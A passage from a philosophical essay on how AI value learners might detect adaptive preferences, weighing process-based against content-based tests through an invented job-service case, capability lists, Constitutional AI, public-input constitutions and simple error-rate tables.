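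The rule for combining shortfalls matters as much as the weights. UNDP adds them up, so a household can make up for a bad roof with a good stove. Nussbaum does not allow this, because she thinks people are owed a threshold level of every capability. In UNDP's example of four invented households, 16 of the 20 people count as poor. The other four live in a household that has lost a child and cooks with solid fuel, but its score of 22 percent is too low to count as poor. If a single shortfall were enough, all 20 would count as poor.

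For adaptive preferences, though, the index's biggest weakness is that it gives everyone in a household the same score. If a nephew who has finished six years of school moves in with Rosa, the household no longer falls short on schooling and its score drops from 1/3 to 1/6, even if Rosa herself has never been to school. If her husband owns the telephone and buys himself a motorbike, the household meets the standard for assets whether or not she is allowed to use either. Sen and Nussbaum worried especially about women who accept less than the men they live with, so a learner would need facts about Rosa as well as her household.

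### From a shortfall to a preference

To tell whether Rosa's preference keeps her poor, the learner needs to know more than that she is poor now. It also needs a forecast of what would happen under each option. Suppose sewing would leave the household's score at 6/18, while the factory's wages would pay for a gas stove and a refrigerator within a year. The family would then no longer count as deprived in cooking fuel or assets, and its score would drop to 4/18. Sewing would therefore keep the household poor, so the test would flag Rosa's preference for it.

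But suppose that if Rosa went out to work, her ten-year-old daughter would leave school to look after the baby. That would add 1/6 to the score for the factory option, bringing it to 7/18. A preference for the factory would now fail the test too, by a wider margin than the preference for sewing. When every option fails, the learner can't use the verdict to choose between them and has to go back to comparing scores.

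The forecast therefore depends on wages, childcare and who decides how the family spends Rosa's pay. A job service probably knows the advertised wage, but it may know nothing about childcare or who controls the money unless it asks.

The choice of indicators also limits what the test can find. UNDP's ten indicators do not include work, safety from violence or the company of other people, so the outside job can affect the score only through things like the stove and the daughter's schooling. If sewing paid as well as the factory, a learner that used the index would find nothing wrong with Rosa's preference, even if she had not left the house for a year. Nussbaum's list would count her isolation, but isolation is much harder to measure than cooking fuel.

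Even so, the facts a content-based test needs are usually easier to get than the facts about Rosa's past. She can name her cooking fuel without having to remember what she once wanted. If the service wrongly guesses from her address that she cooks with wood, she can correct it in one sentence.

But some of the questions are intrusive. The index covers the death of any child in the past five years, and its nutrition indicator requires measuring people's height and weight. UNDP assumes that a household is adequately nourished if none of its members was eligible for measurement. This may be a reasonable way to fill a gap in a survey with trained interviewers. If a job service assumed the same about every user it had not measured, it would count nearly all of them as adequately nourished only because it had no data.

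### Fasting and starving

Even better data on nutrition would also not show whether an undernourished person could have eaten enough. UNDP counts an adult as undernourished if their body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is below 18.5. A person on a long religious fast and a person who cannot get food may both have an index of 18. The pair is a standard example in the literature on Sen's approach to well-being, and Ratti and Graves use it to explain the difference between functionings and capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be it. The two people have the same functioning, but only the one who is fasting could eat.

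A test based on functionings needs only present facts about the person. For nourishment, her weight and body measurements would be enough. But the test treats a religious fast as starvation. This is one reason Nussbaum lists capabilities rather than functionings. She wants governments to provide opportunities that people may leave unused, partly because goods can conflict. Someone whose religion calls for strenuous fasting may be unable to both observe it and be well nourished. She can still value food and want everyone, including herself, to have access to it.

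A test based on capabilities would not classify a fasting person's preference as adaptive. To apply it, though, a learner needs information about what the person could have eaten, which a record of choices does not include. Grocery receipts would look much the same for someone who is fasting and someone who cannot get food.

A content-based test also needs to know whether people can use the options they officially have. A girl with a legal right to schooling lacks the capability for it if the school is too far away, her parents cannot afford the uniform or the teachers rarely turn up. Nussbaum uses reading to separate the parts of a capability. Nearly every child is born with the potential to learn to read, which she calls a basic capability. A child who has learned to read has the internal capability, but has the full capability, also called the combined capability, only if she also has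 something to read.

Researchers use the term "conversion factors" for whatever allows a person to turn a resource into something she can do. Ratti and Graves give the example of a bicycle, which is very useful in the Netherlands, with its cycle paths, but of little use in a desert. Rosa's resource is a job listing, and whether she can use it depends on her skills, the factory's hiring policy, the bus and her family's permission. The service could look up the hiring policy and the bus timetable, but it would probably have to ask her about her family, and she might have good reason not to answer. If it treated the job as open to her because the factory now hires women, it could wrongly conclude that she is able to take it.

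### Whether ability includes seeing the point

Reading is a convenient example because the skill is separate from any opinion about its value. A literate person who thinks novels are a waste of time can still read one. Terlazzo argues that other entries on the list lack this separation. Someone raised to think only of his own interests may have been born with the capacity to care about others and have plenty of people around him. But if he sees no value in caring, he is in an important sense unable to do it. In such cases, the internal part of a capability seems to include being able to value the good.

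When people seem to have a capability but do not use it, Nussbaum advises checking whether long-standing inequality has created emotional barriers before concluding that they have it. On this basis, Terlazzo proposes that Nussbaum's adaptive preferences are failures of internal capability that stop people from properly valuing the capabilities on her list. Nussbaum's advice points towards this conclusion, but she does not draw it herself.

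The verdict on Rosa depends on what capability includes. Suppose that she gave up on the outside job years ago, that sewing leaves her short of some listed good, and that the job is now fully open to her, since the factory hires women, the bus runs and her family has no objection. If capability means skills and outside conditions, she has the capability and chooses not to use it, like the person who fasts. If it also includes seeing the worth of the job, she lacks it. The table compares the three versions of the test, assuming that sewing leaves her equally short of that good in each of her histories.

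| Case | Functionings | Capability as skills and outside conditions | Capability that includes valuing the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starving | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Fasting, but values food | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| Rosa, barred from the job | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Rosa, gave up, job now open | Flags | Passes | Flags |
| Rosa, tried both, job still open | Flags | Passes | Passes if she still sees some worth in the job |

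Once the job is open to each Rosa, only the version in the last column separates the one who gave up from the one who tried both, but the data it needs are hard to get. To find out whether years of exclusion created an emotional barrier, the learner would again have to investigate Rosa's past. It could instead ask whether she now sees any value in outside work, but then anybody who sincerely answers no will fail, however she reached her view. Terlazzo objects that a person who started out deprived could then lose her adaptive preference only by changing her mind, not by thinking it over carefully and reaching the same conclusion.

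Terlazzo's argument about ability is convincing for caring about other people, since caring about someone already involves valuing them, but it is much less convincing for a job. Many people hold jobs they consider worthless, so Rosa could have the ability to work at the factory without valuing the job. For a preference like hers, the version based on skills and outside conditions seems the better account of what she is able to do. The drawback, as with Elster's freedom condition, is that the test stops flagging her preference once the job really becomes available.

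### Can one list fit everyone?

People disagree about what makes a life go well, and any list will make some carefully chosen lives look deficient. A hermit has very little affiliation, and a monk who has taken a vow of poverty might fail UNDP's indicator for assets. Defenders of lists usually reply that the thresholds cover only basic goods that people need for almost any plan of life and are free not to use, so a hermit who could go back to his village tomorrow does not fall below the threshold for affiliation.

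This reply works only for a test based on capabilities. A learner that doesn't know what the hermit could do has to judge him by what he does, and it will flag his solitude just as it flags the fast. So a designer who switches to functionings because the data are easier to collect also gives up the main defence of having a list.

Terlazzo accepts that a list of capabilities leaves people free to act on their own convictions, but she argues that they are also owed respect as authorities on their own good. Suppose someone carefully considers an item on the list and concludes that even the opportunity for it has no value in her life. A state that has adopted the list as an account of what makes a life human will let her live as she likes, but it will hold that she is mistaken about something fundamental. Terlazzo objects to the state taking this view, though not to private individuals doing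 so, because the state has a duty to treat its citizens as equals and would be dividing them into those who can judge their own good and those who cannot.

Nussbaum's later justification, on which people need to accept the list only for political purposes, should avoid this. Terlazzo replies that Nussbaum still described the listed capabilities as part of what makes a life fully human, which is more than a political claim. Terlazzo also thinks adding a condition about deprivation would make matters worse, because two women could then hold the same considered view about schooling, and only the one who grew up with every advantage would have it taken seriously.

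Her own suggestion is to keep lists but use them differently. She would define adaptive preferences as those that people would be very unlikely to want to keep if they reflected on them in better circumstances. A list could then identify conditions, such as hunger or lack of schooling, that tend to stop people from working out what they want. It would not imply that people who reject the goods on it are wrong.

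This use of a list is attractive for a learner because the entries would only have to be good warning signs. Rosa's score of 1/3 would be a reason to look more closely at her preference for sewing, and the choice between 5/18 and 6/18 would matter less. But the learner would then have to find out what she would want after reflecting in better circumstances, and neither her cooking fuel nor her weight can show that.

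## Who chooses the list of goods and how it enters a trained system

A value learner learns from people, so a designer might hope to get the list of goods from them too. The job service could ask the women in Rosa's town which goods nobody should have to go without, and keep those that a majority names. Suppose 100 women answer, and 70 of them once wanted outside work and gave it up. If those 70 now think that a woman doesn't need a job, a fair chance of work gets at most 30 votes and stays off the list. The service then checks Rosa's preference for sewing against the list and finds nothing wrong with it, because most of the women who chose the list had adapted in the same way she had.

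Choosing the list by vote is not entirely circular, because a vote records what someone thinks people should have, which may differ from what she wants for herself. Rosa could prefer to sew and still think the factory was wrong to turn women away. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a similar distinction between preferences about one's own welfare and judgements that take morality into account, and warn that the answers researchers collect may reflect neither. A designer who wants a list would do better to ask what every woman's daughter should be able to do than to add up what the women choose.

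But people's judgements also adapt to their circumstances. Suppose a good needed the support of three quarters of women to get onto the list. In the Nigerian surveys on wife-beating that Baber discusses, 56 percent of women did not accept beating in 2003, and 79 percent did not ten years later. If all of these women counted as supporters of safety from beating, that good would have failed in 2003 and passed ten years later. Baber thinks many of the women were only reporting the local rules, but a poll would have counted their answers anyway.

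Someone also has to decide what to ask. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, and that picking a few requires some idea of what is valuable. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher might ask whether she would tell an unkind truth, but only a researcher who already knows what integrity is would think of that question. A service that never asks Rosa about company will not learn whether being alone all day bothers her. The paper makes the same objection to "laundered" preferences, which are preferences corrected for bias or ignorance. Someone has to decide what counts as bias or full information, and the preferences don't settle that.

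### A philosopher's list or a public discussion

Nussbaum wrote her list herself. She calls it open to revision, and she keeps the entries abstract so that each country can work out the details through its own politics. She argues for the entries from what a decent human life requires, so an entry stays on the list even if poor women have low expectations. She uses desires as secondary support for the entries, and she most trusts the desires of people who have had the good in question. For example, someone who has learned to read rarely wants to be illiterate again.

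This avoids the circularity in Rosa's case, but it doesn't settle who revises the list. If Nussbaum drops an entry whenever enough poor women tell her it doesn't matter, their adaptation shapes the list after all. If she discounts what they say because they may have adapted, they have no way to correct her when she is wrong.

Sen declined to write a list. He accepted lists made for a particular purpose, and had helped design the United Nations' Human Development Index, which covers health, education and income. But in articles published in 2004 and 2005, he objected to a single canonical list that theorists fix without public discussion. One reason was that circumstances change. For India in 1947, he would have ranked basic schooling and health well above being able to communicate across the country and beyond. Once the internet existed, access to it became an important capability. He also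 thought that people learn what a capability is worth by arguing about it, and that a list fixed in advance would limit this learning.

Nussbaum argued in 2003 that Sen could not avoid taking a position on which freedoms matter more. Some freedoms are bad for other people, such as a company's freedom to pollute, so nobody can simply favour more freedom. To call the factory's hiring policy unjust, Sen would have to hold that a woman's chance of work matters more than the employer's freedom to hire whom he likes. Nussbaum seems right, and her point applies more strongly to software than to a political philosopher, who can leave the question open indefinitely. A content-based test needs a definite list whenever the service runs it.

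Public discussion deals with circularity better than a poll because somebody can ask why a participant believes "factories are no place for a woman" instead of just counting it as a vote. This depends on who takes part. Women whose families keep them at home are the least likely to come, or to speak freely if their husbands are in the room. If every woman present has adapted, there may be nobody to ask why.

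### Standards for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align a system with a list of standards for its social role, rather than a list of goods, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. A narrow system needs only standards for its task, while a general assistant needs an ideal of good assistance. On their account, a good assistant stays uncertain about what a person wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It also lets her values change, but only in acceptable ways.

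For a job service, the standards might be to show people every job they could do, to tell the truth about who is hiring, and never to hide a listing because of someone's sex. People could agree on these much more easily than on a list of human goods, because none of them requires a view on whether sewing is good for Rosa. But they don't amount to a content-based test, since a service could meet all of them without evaluating her isolation. Deciding which ways of changing one's values are "acceptable" also raises the problem of adaptive preferences again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may adapt to an oppressive environment, and that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate change.

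Negotiation can also reproduce the circle. In a town where nearly everyone thinks wives belong at home, people might agree that a decent service doesn't offer them factory work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system will almost certainly do harm if most of the people rating its answers are insensitive to some kind of discrimination. They suggest choosing raters from among the people a harm affects most, who tend to know more about it. This is good advice for insults and slurs, but it may backfire for adaptive preferences, because the women most affected by the closed factory may be the least likely to object.

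They also suggest putting all the weight on whoever objects most strongly when people disagree sharply, which works better. If 99 women have stopped minding the factory's policy and one still resents it, her objection is enough. But the rule would give the same weight to a husband who is furious at the idea of his wife going out to work. To exclude his objection, the designer needs a prior view about what women are entitled to.

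Human rights law already offers such a view. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic use it to define the ethical terms in its guidance for Claude, and they name the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one of the texts. The Declaration covers work, education and an adequate standard of living, so a designer could take most of what Rosa's case needs from it. Governments negotiated it in 1948, so it was not written to defend a job-matching service. But it sets no thresholds, and the designer would still have to decide how poor a chance of work is too poor.

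### From a list to a system's behaviour

A designer who has settled on a list that includes a fair chance of work can get it into the system by grading outputs against it during training. Anthropic's version of this, Constitutional AI, starts with principles in ordinary language. The model answers a question, criticises its answer in light of a principle and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then produces pairs of answers, and a grading model picks the one that fits the principles better. These picks replace the human comparisons used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

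For Rosa, a principle might be "choose the answer that leaves the user with more real opportunities for work". The grader would then favour an answer that mentions the factory over one that offers only sewing. The designer's judgement enters through the wording, but the grader's interpretation matters just as much, since "real opportunities" could mean many things. Another principle, such as "respect the user's stated wishes", might favour the other answer. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, warn that when principles conflict, the grading model acts as a "black-box moral arbiter", and it is unclear how it settles the conflict. Edelman and colleagues add that vague principles fail in new situations, so developers have to keep patching them. They would prefer to represent values in a more structured form, but admit work on this is still mostly theoretical.

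A designer could instead add a well-being score to the reward. In the simplest case, the reward for an option is

R = U − λ · D

U is how much Rosa values the option, judging by her choices. D is her household's deprivation score on the UNDP index, and λ is the weight the designer gives to deprivation. Suppose she values sewing at 2 and the factory job at 0. In the example where factory wages would pay for a gas stove and a refrigerator, D is 6/18 with sewing and 4/18 with the factory. The factory gets the higher reward when λ × 2/18 is more than 2, which means when λ is above 18. The designer cannot learn from any amount of data about Rosa whether λ should be 10 or 30, because λ sets how much of what she wants the service may give up to make her less poor.

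The scale of U also depends partly on an assumption, since Rosa's choices fit a preference of 1 unit equally well if the designer sets β at 2 instead of 1. With the smaller preference, the factory scores higher once λ is above 9. A designer who sets λ at 12 will therefore steer her towards sewing if β is 1 and towards the factory if β is 2. Some developers train separate reward models for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, which makes the trade-offs easier to inspect. The system still has to give one answer, so somebody has to decide how to weigh the scores.

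The choice of measure can also reintroduce adaptation. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others could be an early sign of whether she will flourish. They draw on the same psychological tradition as the Relative Autonomy Index, on which the Rosa who gave up on the job scored high. If the service rewarded a sense of autonomy, it would have no incentive to change her preference.

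A designer can also leave the trained model unchanged and apply a rule when the system answers. For example, whenever someone has taken the same kind of work ten weeks running, the service adds one listing of another kind. Anyone can read such a rule and see the designer's judgement in the choice of ten weeks and one listing, and the designer can change it quickly. But a rule only covers cases the designer foresaw. This one would not help a woman who alternates between sewing and laundry because those are the only jobs her family permits.

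### What developers publish

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move away from training the model on a simple list of principles. Anthropic calls the document a crucial part of its training process. Amanda Askell wrote most of the constitution, and colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models also contributed.

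In its passage on well-being, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to weigh "the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest" and without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. This is close to Bruckner's test and has the same weakness, because if Rosa had given up on the factory, she could sincerely endorse a service that sends her only sewing.

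Anthropic also gives something like a short list of goods and bads, which it attributes to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. It counts flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and honesty, encouraging connection and supporting a person's growth as signs of care. These considerations conflict in Rosa's case, because sending her more home work may deepen her isolation, while pushing her towards the factory may be paternalistic. Anthropic gives no thresholds or weights for resolving the conflict. It says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and that how much latitude to give users is a difficult question. In practice, the trained model therefore makes much of the decision about Rosa.

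OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", and that they should avoid steering people with an agenda but try to understand a user's goals and offer criticism where appropriate. This resembles a standard for a role more than a list of goods. An assistant that followed it would tell Rosa the truth about the factory if she asked, but it might never raise the subject, since doing so could make it look as if it had an agenda.

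Critics have asked whose values these are. A commentary in Lawfare describes Anthropic's constitution as aggressively "WEIRD", social scientists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. It objects that the document treats the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. That could matter if Rosa cares most about her family's standing. But if her family keeps her from working, giving the family more weight would make her adaptation harder to detect. In China, as Laukkonen and colleagues note, the law requires generative AI systems to conform to core socialist values, so the Communist Party chooses the list and developers apply it.

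### Asking the public

The companies have also consulted the public, and Laukkonen and colleagues describe the main exercises. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs public consultations on technology. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to match the population demographically and screened for some familiarity with AI. Participants used an online platform called Polis to propose statements and vote on each other's, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the results into a public constitution and trained a model on it. The model showed less bias on several social measures and did equally well on standard benchmarks.

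The Collective Intelligence Project ran a similar exercise for OpenAI in 2023, in which about as many people ranked the risks of AI. They worried about misuse and relying on AI too much, and they wanted regulation. OpenAI later surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the Model Spec. The company made the final decisions. It changed parts of the Spec where the two differed, but rejected some proposals as too risky, including ones on customised political content and erotica.

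These samples leave out most people in Rosa's position. Nobody outside the United States took part in writing Anthropic's public constitution, and online recruitment misses people who have no internet access or who share a phone with a relative. If 2 percent of the world's adults had preferences shaped by severe deprivation, even a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them, and a procedure that selects statements with broad support could easily leave out their views.

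Adding more people from places like Rosa's town would be fairer but might not produce a better list. Most American women have been free to take a job outside the home, so people in an American sample would probably want a fair chance of work on the list, while people in Rosa's town might not. Leaving Rosa out is one way to stop her adaptation from shaping the standard, but then other people have decided what she needs without asking her. Public-input exercises have mostly aimed at legitimacy, which is a reason to include her, but avoiding circularity requires people who have had the options she lacked. One sample can include both groups, but someone still has to decide how much each counts when they disagree.

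### The case for building in flourishing

*Positive Alignment* is the fullest recent argument that developers should aim at human flourishing as well as safety. Its contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that most alignment work tries to stop systems doing harm, which sets a minimum but doesn't specify what a good system would do beyond it. Following preferences doesn't solve this problem, because people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding. Aiming only at safety doesn't make a developer neutral either. A system that refuses to explain bomb-making but helps to run a factory farm more efficiently reflects a view about which harms count.

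The last of these arguments applies directly to adaptive preferences. A service that only follows Rosa's choices also reflects a position, that whatever she has come to accept is good enough. Laukkonen and colleagues compare a good system to a doctor, who promotes health rather than merely carrying out instructions but leaves the final decision to the patient.

They take the danger of paternalism seriously and decline to choose a single theory of well-being. They mention some values that recur across many cultures, including bodily and psychological safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life and taking part in a moral community, but they say even these are not universal. Their main safeguard is consent. A user may authorise a system to hold her to her longer-term goals, but nobody should set those goals for her. Different communities should also be able to adapt systems to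 their own values, with oversight spread across many centres.

Consent works well for someone like Diana, the tired woman in Carroll and colleagues' example, who could give her trainer permission while she is full of energy to nudge her later. It would also work for Rosa if she still wanted the job, but it does little once she has given up, because she no longer has a goal that the service could hold her to. Adapting the system to her community could make matters worse if the restriction comes from that community. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when a system may resist a person's stated preferences and who has the standing to define flourishing.

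### Keeping the list up to date

Laukkonen and colleagues also worry that any framework which treats human good as settled will soon become oppressive. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, illustrates the danger with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI. If its participants had built AI, aligned it to their own values and deployed it as widely as today's language models, most people today would consider its values repressive. Retraining would fix this, but it is expensive, so developers may put it off. Freedman proposes a cheaper way to keep a system's values up to date.

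Her method starts by learning a small set of basic reward functions from many people's comparisons. A person's own reward function is then a weighted mix of the basic ones:

R = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_K V_K

The basic functions V are the same for everyone, and only the weights w differ from person to person. To answer a question, the system generates several candidate answers. A "jury" of the resulting personal reward functions ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, developers ask new people a few of the original questions, work out their weights and add their reward functions to the jury. The basic functions stay the same, so updating takes little work.

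Freedman tested this with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. She weighted their moral concerns, six in all, including equality, authority and purity, based on broad assumptions about each period. The reward functions she inferred from their comparisons ordered pairs of answers correctly 86 to 91 percent of the time. She then had juries of 30 vote on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. On gender equality, each century's jury had its own favourite answer under all four voting rules she used. A jury drawn equally from all three centuries most often chose the sixteenth-century favourite under two of the rules and the twentieth-century favourite under the other two. So whoever picks the voting rule can decide what the system tells people about women's equality. Freedman warns that choices like this could make unrepresentative results look democratically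 legitimate.

She also proves a limit on the error from out-of-date jurors. If developers keep only jurors from the last ω rounds of recruitment, and the population's values move by at most δ per round, this error is at most (ω − 1)δ/2, or 2δ with five rounds. The limit excludes errors from sampling and from estimating each juror's weights.

This is a good reply to the worry about freezing values, as long as the simulations hold up with real people. It doesn't help with circularity, because the method follows change in any direction. Freedman says it is indifferent to the direction of time, which allowed her to test it on the past. If the factory closes to women and over ten years they stop wanting to work there, each new jury will care less about outside work, and the system will follow them. The fixed basic functions cause a different problem. If people come to care about something that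 no mix of those functions can express, as in Sen's example of the internet, new weights won't capture it.

To update a list without copying adaptation into it, developers would have to know why values had changed. Edelman and colleagues want representations of value that could distinguish a change someone would endorse after reconsidering what matters from drift under outside pressure. Updating the list would then depend on a process-based test, and so on facts about people's pasts. A simpler rule would be to recruit only jurors who have had a real chance at the good in question. Nussbaum similarly trusts the desires of people who have learned to read. For work outside the home, the jury would consist of women who could have taken a factory job, whether or not they did. Developers could often identify them from hiring records. But in a town where the factory has never hired women, there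 would be no such jurors, and the service would have to recruit them from elsewhere.

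## The errors each test makes

Nobody can count either test's errors the way doctors count those of a quick test for a disease, by checking it against a slower, more reliable test. To show that a test has wrongly flagged Rosa's preference for sewing, somebody must already know whether the preference is adaptive, and the two kinds of test can disagree about that. Suppose she gave up on the factory job, but her sewing now pays well and friends often come round to sew with her. Elster's test counts her preference as adaptive because of how it formed, while a content-based test finds it fine because she isn't short of anything on the list. If Elster is right about what an adaptive preference is, the content-based test has missed one, but if content is what matters, his test has raised a false alarm. Each test is wrong by its own definition only when its data are bad.

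Philosophers have not settled which definition to use. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* describes many competing explanations of what makes these preferences a problem and reports no consensus. Philosophers disagree partly because people want the concept for different purposes. Terlazzo (2015), in *Adaptive preferences*, distinguishes well-being accounts, which philosophers develop for their own sake, from political accounts, which are meant to help reduce oppression. A campaigner against the factory's hiring policy may have good reason to count Rosa's preference as adaptive, while a careers adviser who only wants to know what would be good for her now may not.

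The word "preference" also covers several things. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) proposes replacing it with four terms: beliefs, choices, desires and values. Rosa might choose sewing because she believes the factory won't hire her, but still desire a wage of her own and value her family's respect. Her beliefs could have adapted while her desires had not, and a test that gives a single verdict on her preference would be partly wrong.

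### A working standard

We can compare the tests by asking what a person would choose after living with the wider options. Suppose Rosa could spend a year with both jobs open to her, try each, and face no trouble from her family. Her preference for sewing is adaptive if she formed it while the outside job was closed to her, would turn that job down if offered it today, and would choose it after the year. If she would still choose sewing after the year, her preference is genuine. The second condition excludes a woman who was merely barred from the outside job, since she would accept it today.

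Khader uses a similar idea in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed under conditions that do not favour flourishing, and that the person might be persuaded to change by examining it and experiencing better conditions. The working standard uses only the last part of her definition, because including flourishing would bias the comparison towards the content-based test.

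A serious fault of the standard is that it counts the most thorough adaptation as genuine. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses poor women who still prefer subordination to men after they gain access to microfinance, and argues that neither Nussbaum's nor Baber's account explains all such cases. If these women would never change their minds, their preferences pass the standard. A defender could reply that a loan may not have widened their options very much. Khader discusses a woman whose husband becomes more violent as her earnings rise. A woman in that position has gained an income but not much freedom to use it. But then it is hard to tell whether someone has kept her preference despite having wider options or has never really had wider options.

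The standard can also count a genuine preference as adaptive, because a year at the factory could give Rosa a new preference. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people persist with a failing course of action because they have already invested in it, even when stopping would be best. Rosa might stay at the factory because she has learned the machines and lost her sewing customers, even though she was happier at home.

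The standard also gives an awkward result for a man who lost interest in gambling when his casino closed. If it reopened, he might be there every night after a year. The standard would then count his present lack of interest as adaptive, but few people would want a service to help him start gambling again. The obvious fix is to consider only options worth having, but that requires a list of what is good for people.

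Even so, the standard is good enough for a comparison. It relies on the person's own eventual choice, it doesn't make either test correct by definition, and a trial that opened a closed option could estimate how many people in a group it applies to. The errors below are counted by this standard, and someone who rejects it would count them differently.

### Who each test gets wrong

| | Flags a genuine preference | Clears an adaptive preference |
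|---|---|---|
| Process-based test | People who came to like what they had to settle for | People who never wanted anything else |
| Content-based test | People who chose an austere life | People resigned to a loss that leaves them above the threshold, or to losing a good that is not on the list |

Flagging a preference leads to an overriding error only if the learner acts against that preference. Clearing an adaptive preference leads to an entrenching error if the learner keeps serving it as before.

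Process-based tests wrongly flag people whose second choice turned out well. Suppose a man loses his hearing at twenty and misses it badly. Over the years, without deciding to, he stops wanting it back, and he comes to love sign language and the friends he has made through it. Elster's test flags him because losing his hearing caused him to stop wanting it. But if he would choose his present life even after a year with his hearing restored, the test is wrong about him by the working standard.

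Cases like his are common enough to matter. *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) starts from the fact that many disabled people deny that disability is a disadvantage, although many others assume it is. Routinely mistrusting them is an epistemic injustice, which means it wrongs them by not believing them as they deserve. But people also adapt to mistreatment, and taking their satisfaction at face value may leave an injustice in place. The same person can have both kinds of preference. The deaf man may also have stopped asking his employer for an interpreter, though after a year with one he might never agree to work without one again. A learner that trusted either all of his preferences or none of them would be wrong about one.

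Process-based tests miss people like Jayamma, if she really never expected better treatment, and people who accept deprivation after careful thought. In *Adaptive Preferences*, a handbook chapter, Khader warns against looking only for low ambition. A woman may aspire to be the kind of wife who does not deserve a beating, and may work hard at it.

Content-based tests wrongly flag some preferences for austerity. A test based on capabilities can handle the religious fast, because the person could eat, but it does less well with choices that people cannot take back. Suppose a woman gives away her house and savings to join a religious order, after many years of thought, and at seventy she has no way to return to her old life. She now lacks the capability for property as well as the property itself, so the test flags her preference for poverty, even though she chose it when she had every alternative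 and would choose it again.

A content-based test can easily miss resignation in people who meet its thresholds. Suppose a hospital never lets women become surgeons, and a doctor who wanted to be one now says that she prefers routine clinics. She is healthy, well paid and highly educated, so a test with thresholds for health, income and schooling would not flag her preference, even if a year in the operating theatre would change her mind. The test's list can also leave out what someone has lost. If a government bans a minority language from schools, parents may eventually stop caring whether their children speak it, and a test whose list does not include language would miss the change.

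Elster's test could detect adaptive preferences in the doctor and the parents, because they lost something they had wanted, while a content-based test could detect them in Jayamma. The two kinds of test therefore miss partly different cases, but neither is much use when a person keeps the relevant facts to herself.

### When difference looks like deprivation

Much of the evidence about overriding errors comes from development work, where agencies try to decide which poor people's preferences to question. Khader describes three mistakes outsiders make. The first is to treat a forced choice as a preference, as in Vasanti's case. The second is to overlook a trade-off that circumstances impose. A woman may risk HIV infection because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband and could put her income and physical safety at risk. An agency that looked only at her health would conclude that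 she didn't value it enough. The third is to mistake cultural difference for deprivation, when people may be living well in a way the outsider doesn't recognise.

Khader's best example of how badly outsiders can misread behaviour concerns food. Sen thought that women in South Asia had come to believe they deserved less food than men. In 1997 the economist Bina Agarwal argued that they were getting food covertly. As Khader recounts it, the women held secret picnics, and some pretended to be possessed by spirits so that they could eat foods normally forbidden to them. They accepted less in front of their husbands because they depended on their husbands' favour, and being a good wife was the safest way to stay fed in the long run. If the women already objected to the inequality, a programme to raise their self-esteem would have helped them little.

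A value learner could easily repeat this mistake. If it observed only family meals, it would see the women take less food week after week and infer that they wanted less. A content-based test that used the same records would flag the women as deprived but would not detect the picnics. Weighing the women would show whether they were undernourished, but not what they wanted. The women hid their behaviour from their families, so a learner that relied on what the family could see would miss it too.

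Agarwal's women wanted more food, so an agency that helped them get it would not have overridden their preferences. Trying to change their minds would have been the mistake. A clearer case of a preference that is merely different would be that of a woman who puts her wages into a fund she shares with her husband's parents and brothers. Suppose she has a say in how they spend it, relies on it when she is ill, and would keep the arrangement after a year of running her own finances. A list that counts a personal bank account as part of control over one's environment would flag her preference as adaptive. If a service then urged her to open an account in secret, it would make an overriding error and might start a family quarrel.

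Khader reports Alison Jaggar's observation that most theorists of adaptive preference live in the global North, while most of the people they write about live in the South. Such a theorist has many chances to mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. Khader's remedy is a minimal, deliberately vague idea of flourishing that people work out across cultures. Interveners and the people concerned then refine it together. This should make the mistake less common, but a learner cannot check a bank balance against a vague standard until somebody makes the standard precise, and cultural assumptions can return at that step.

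None of this shows how common overriding errors are. Agarwal reinterpreted behaviour that others had seen differently, and some of the women may really have believed that they deserved less. But even people who can visit a village and ask questions can make the mistakes Khader describes. A job service with fifty entries about Rosa has far less information, so it would probably make them more often.

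### Errors among 1,000 people

How many errors a test makes depends heavily on how common adaptive preferences are. In an invented example, 1,000 people use the job service, and 100 of them have adaptive preferences by the working standard. A test flags 80 percent of these 100 people and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 900, so it flags 80 people correctly and 90 wrongly. If 500 of the 1,000 had adaptive preferences, the same test would flag 400 people correctly and 50 wrongly.

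| | 100 have adapted | 500 have adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and adaptive | 80 | 400 |
| Flagged, but genuine | 90 | 50 |
| Total flagged | 170 | 450 |
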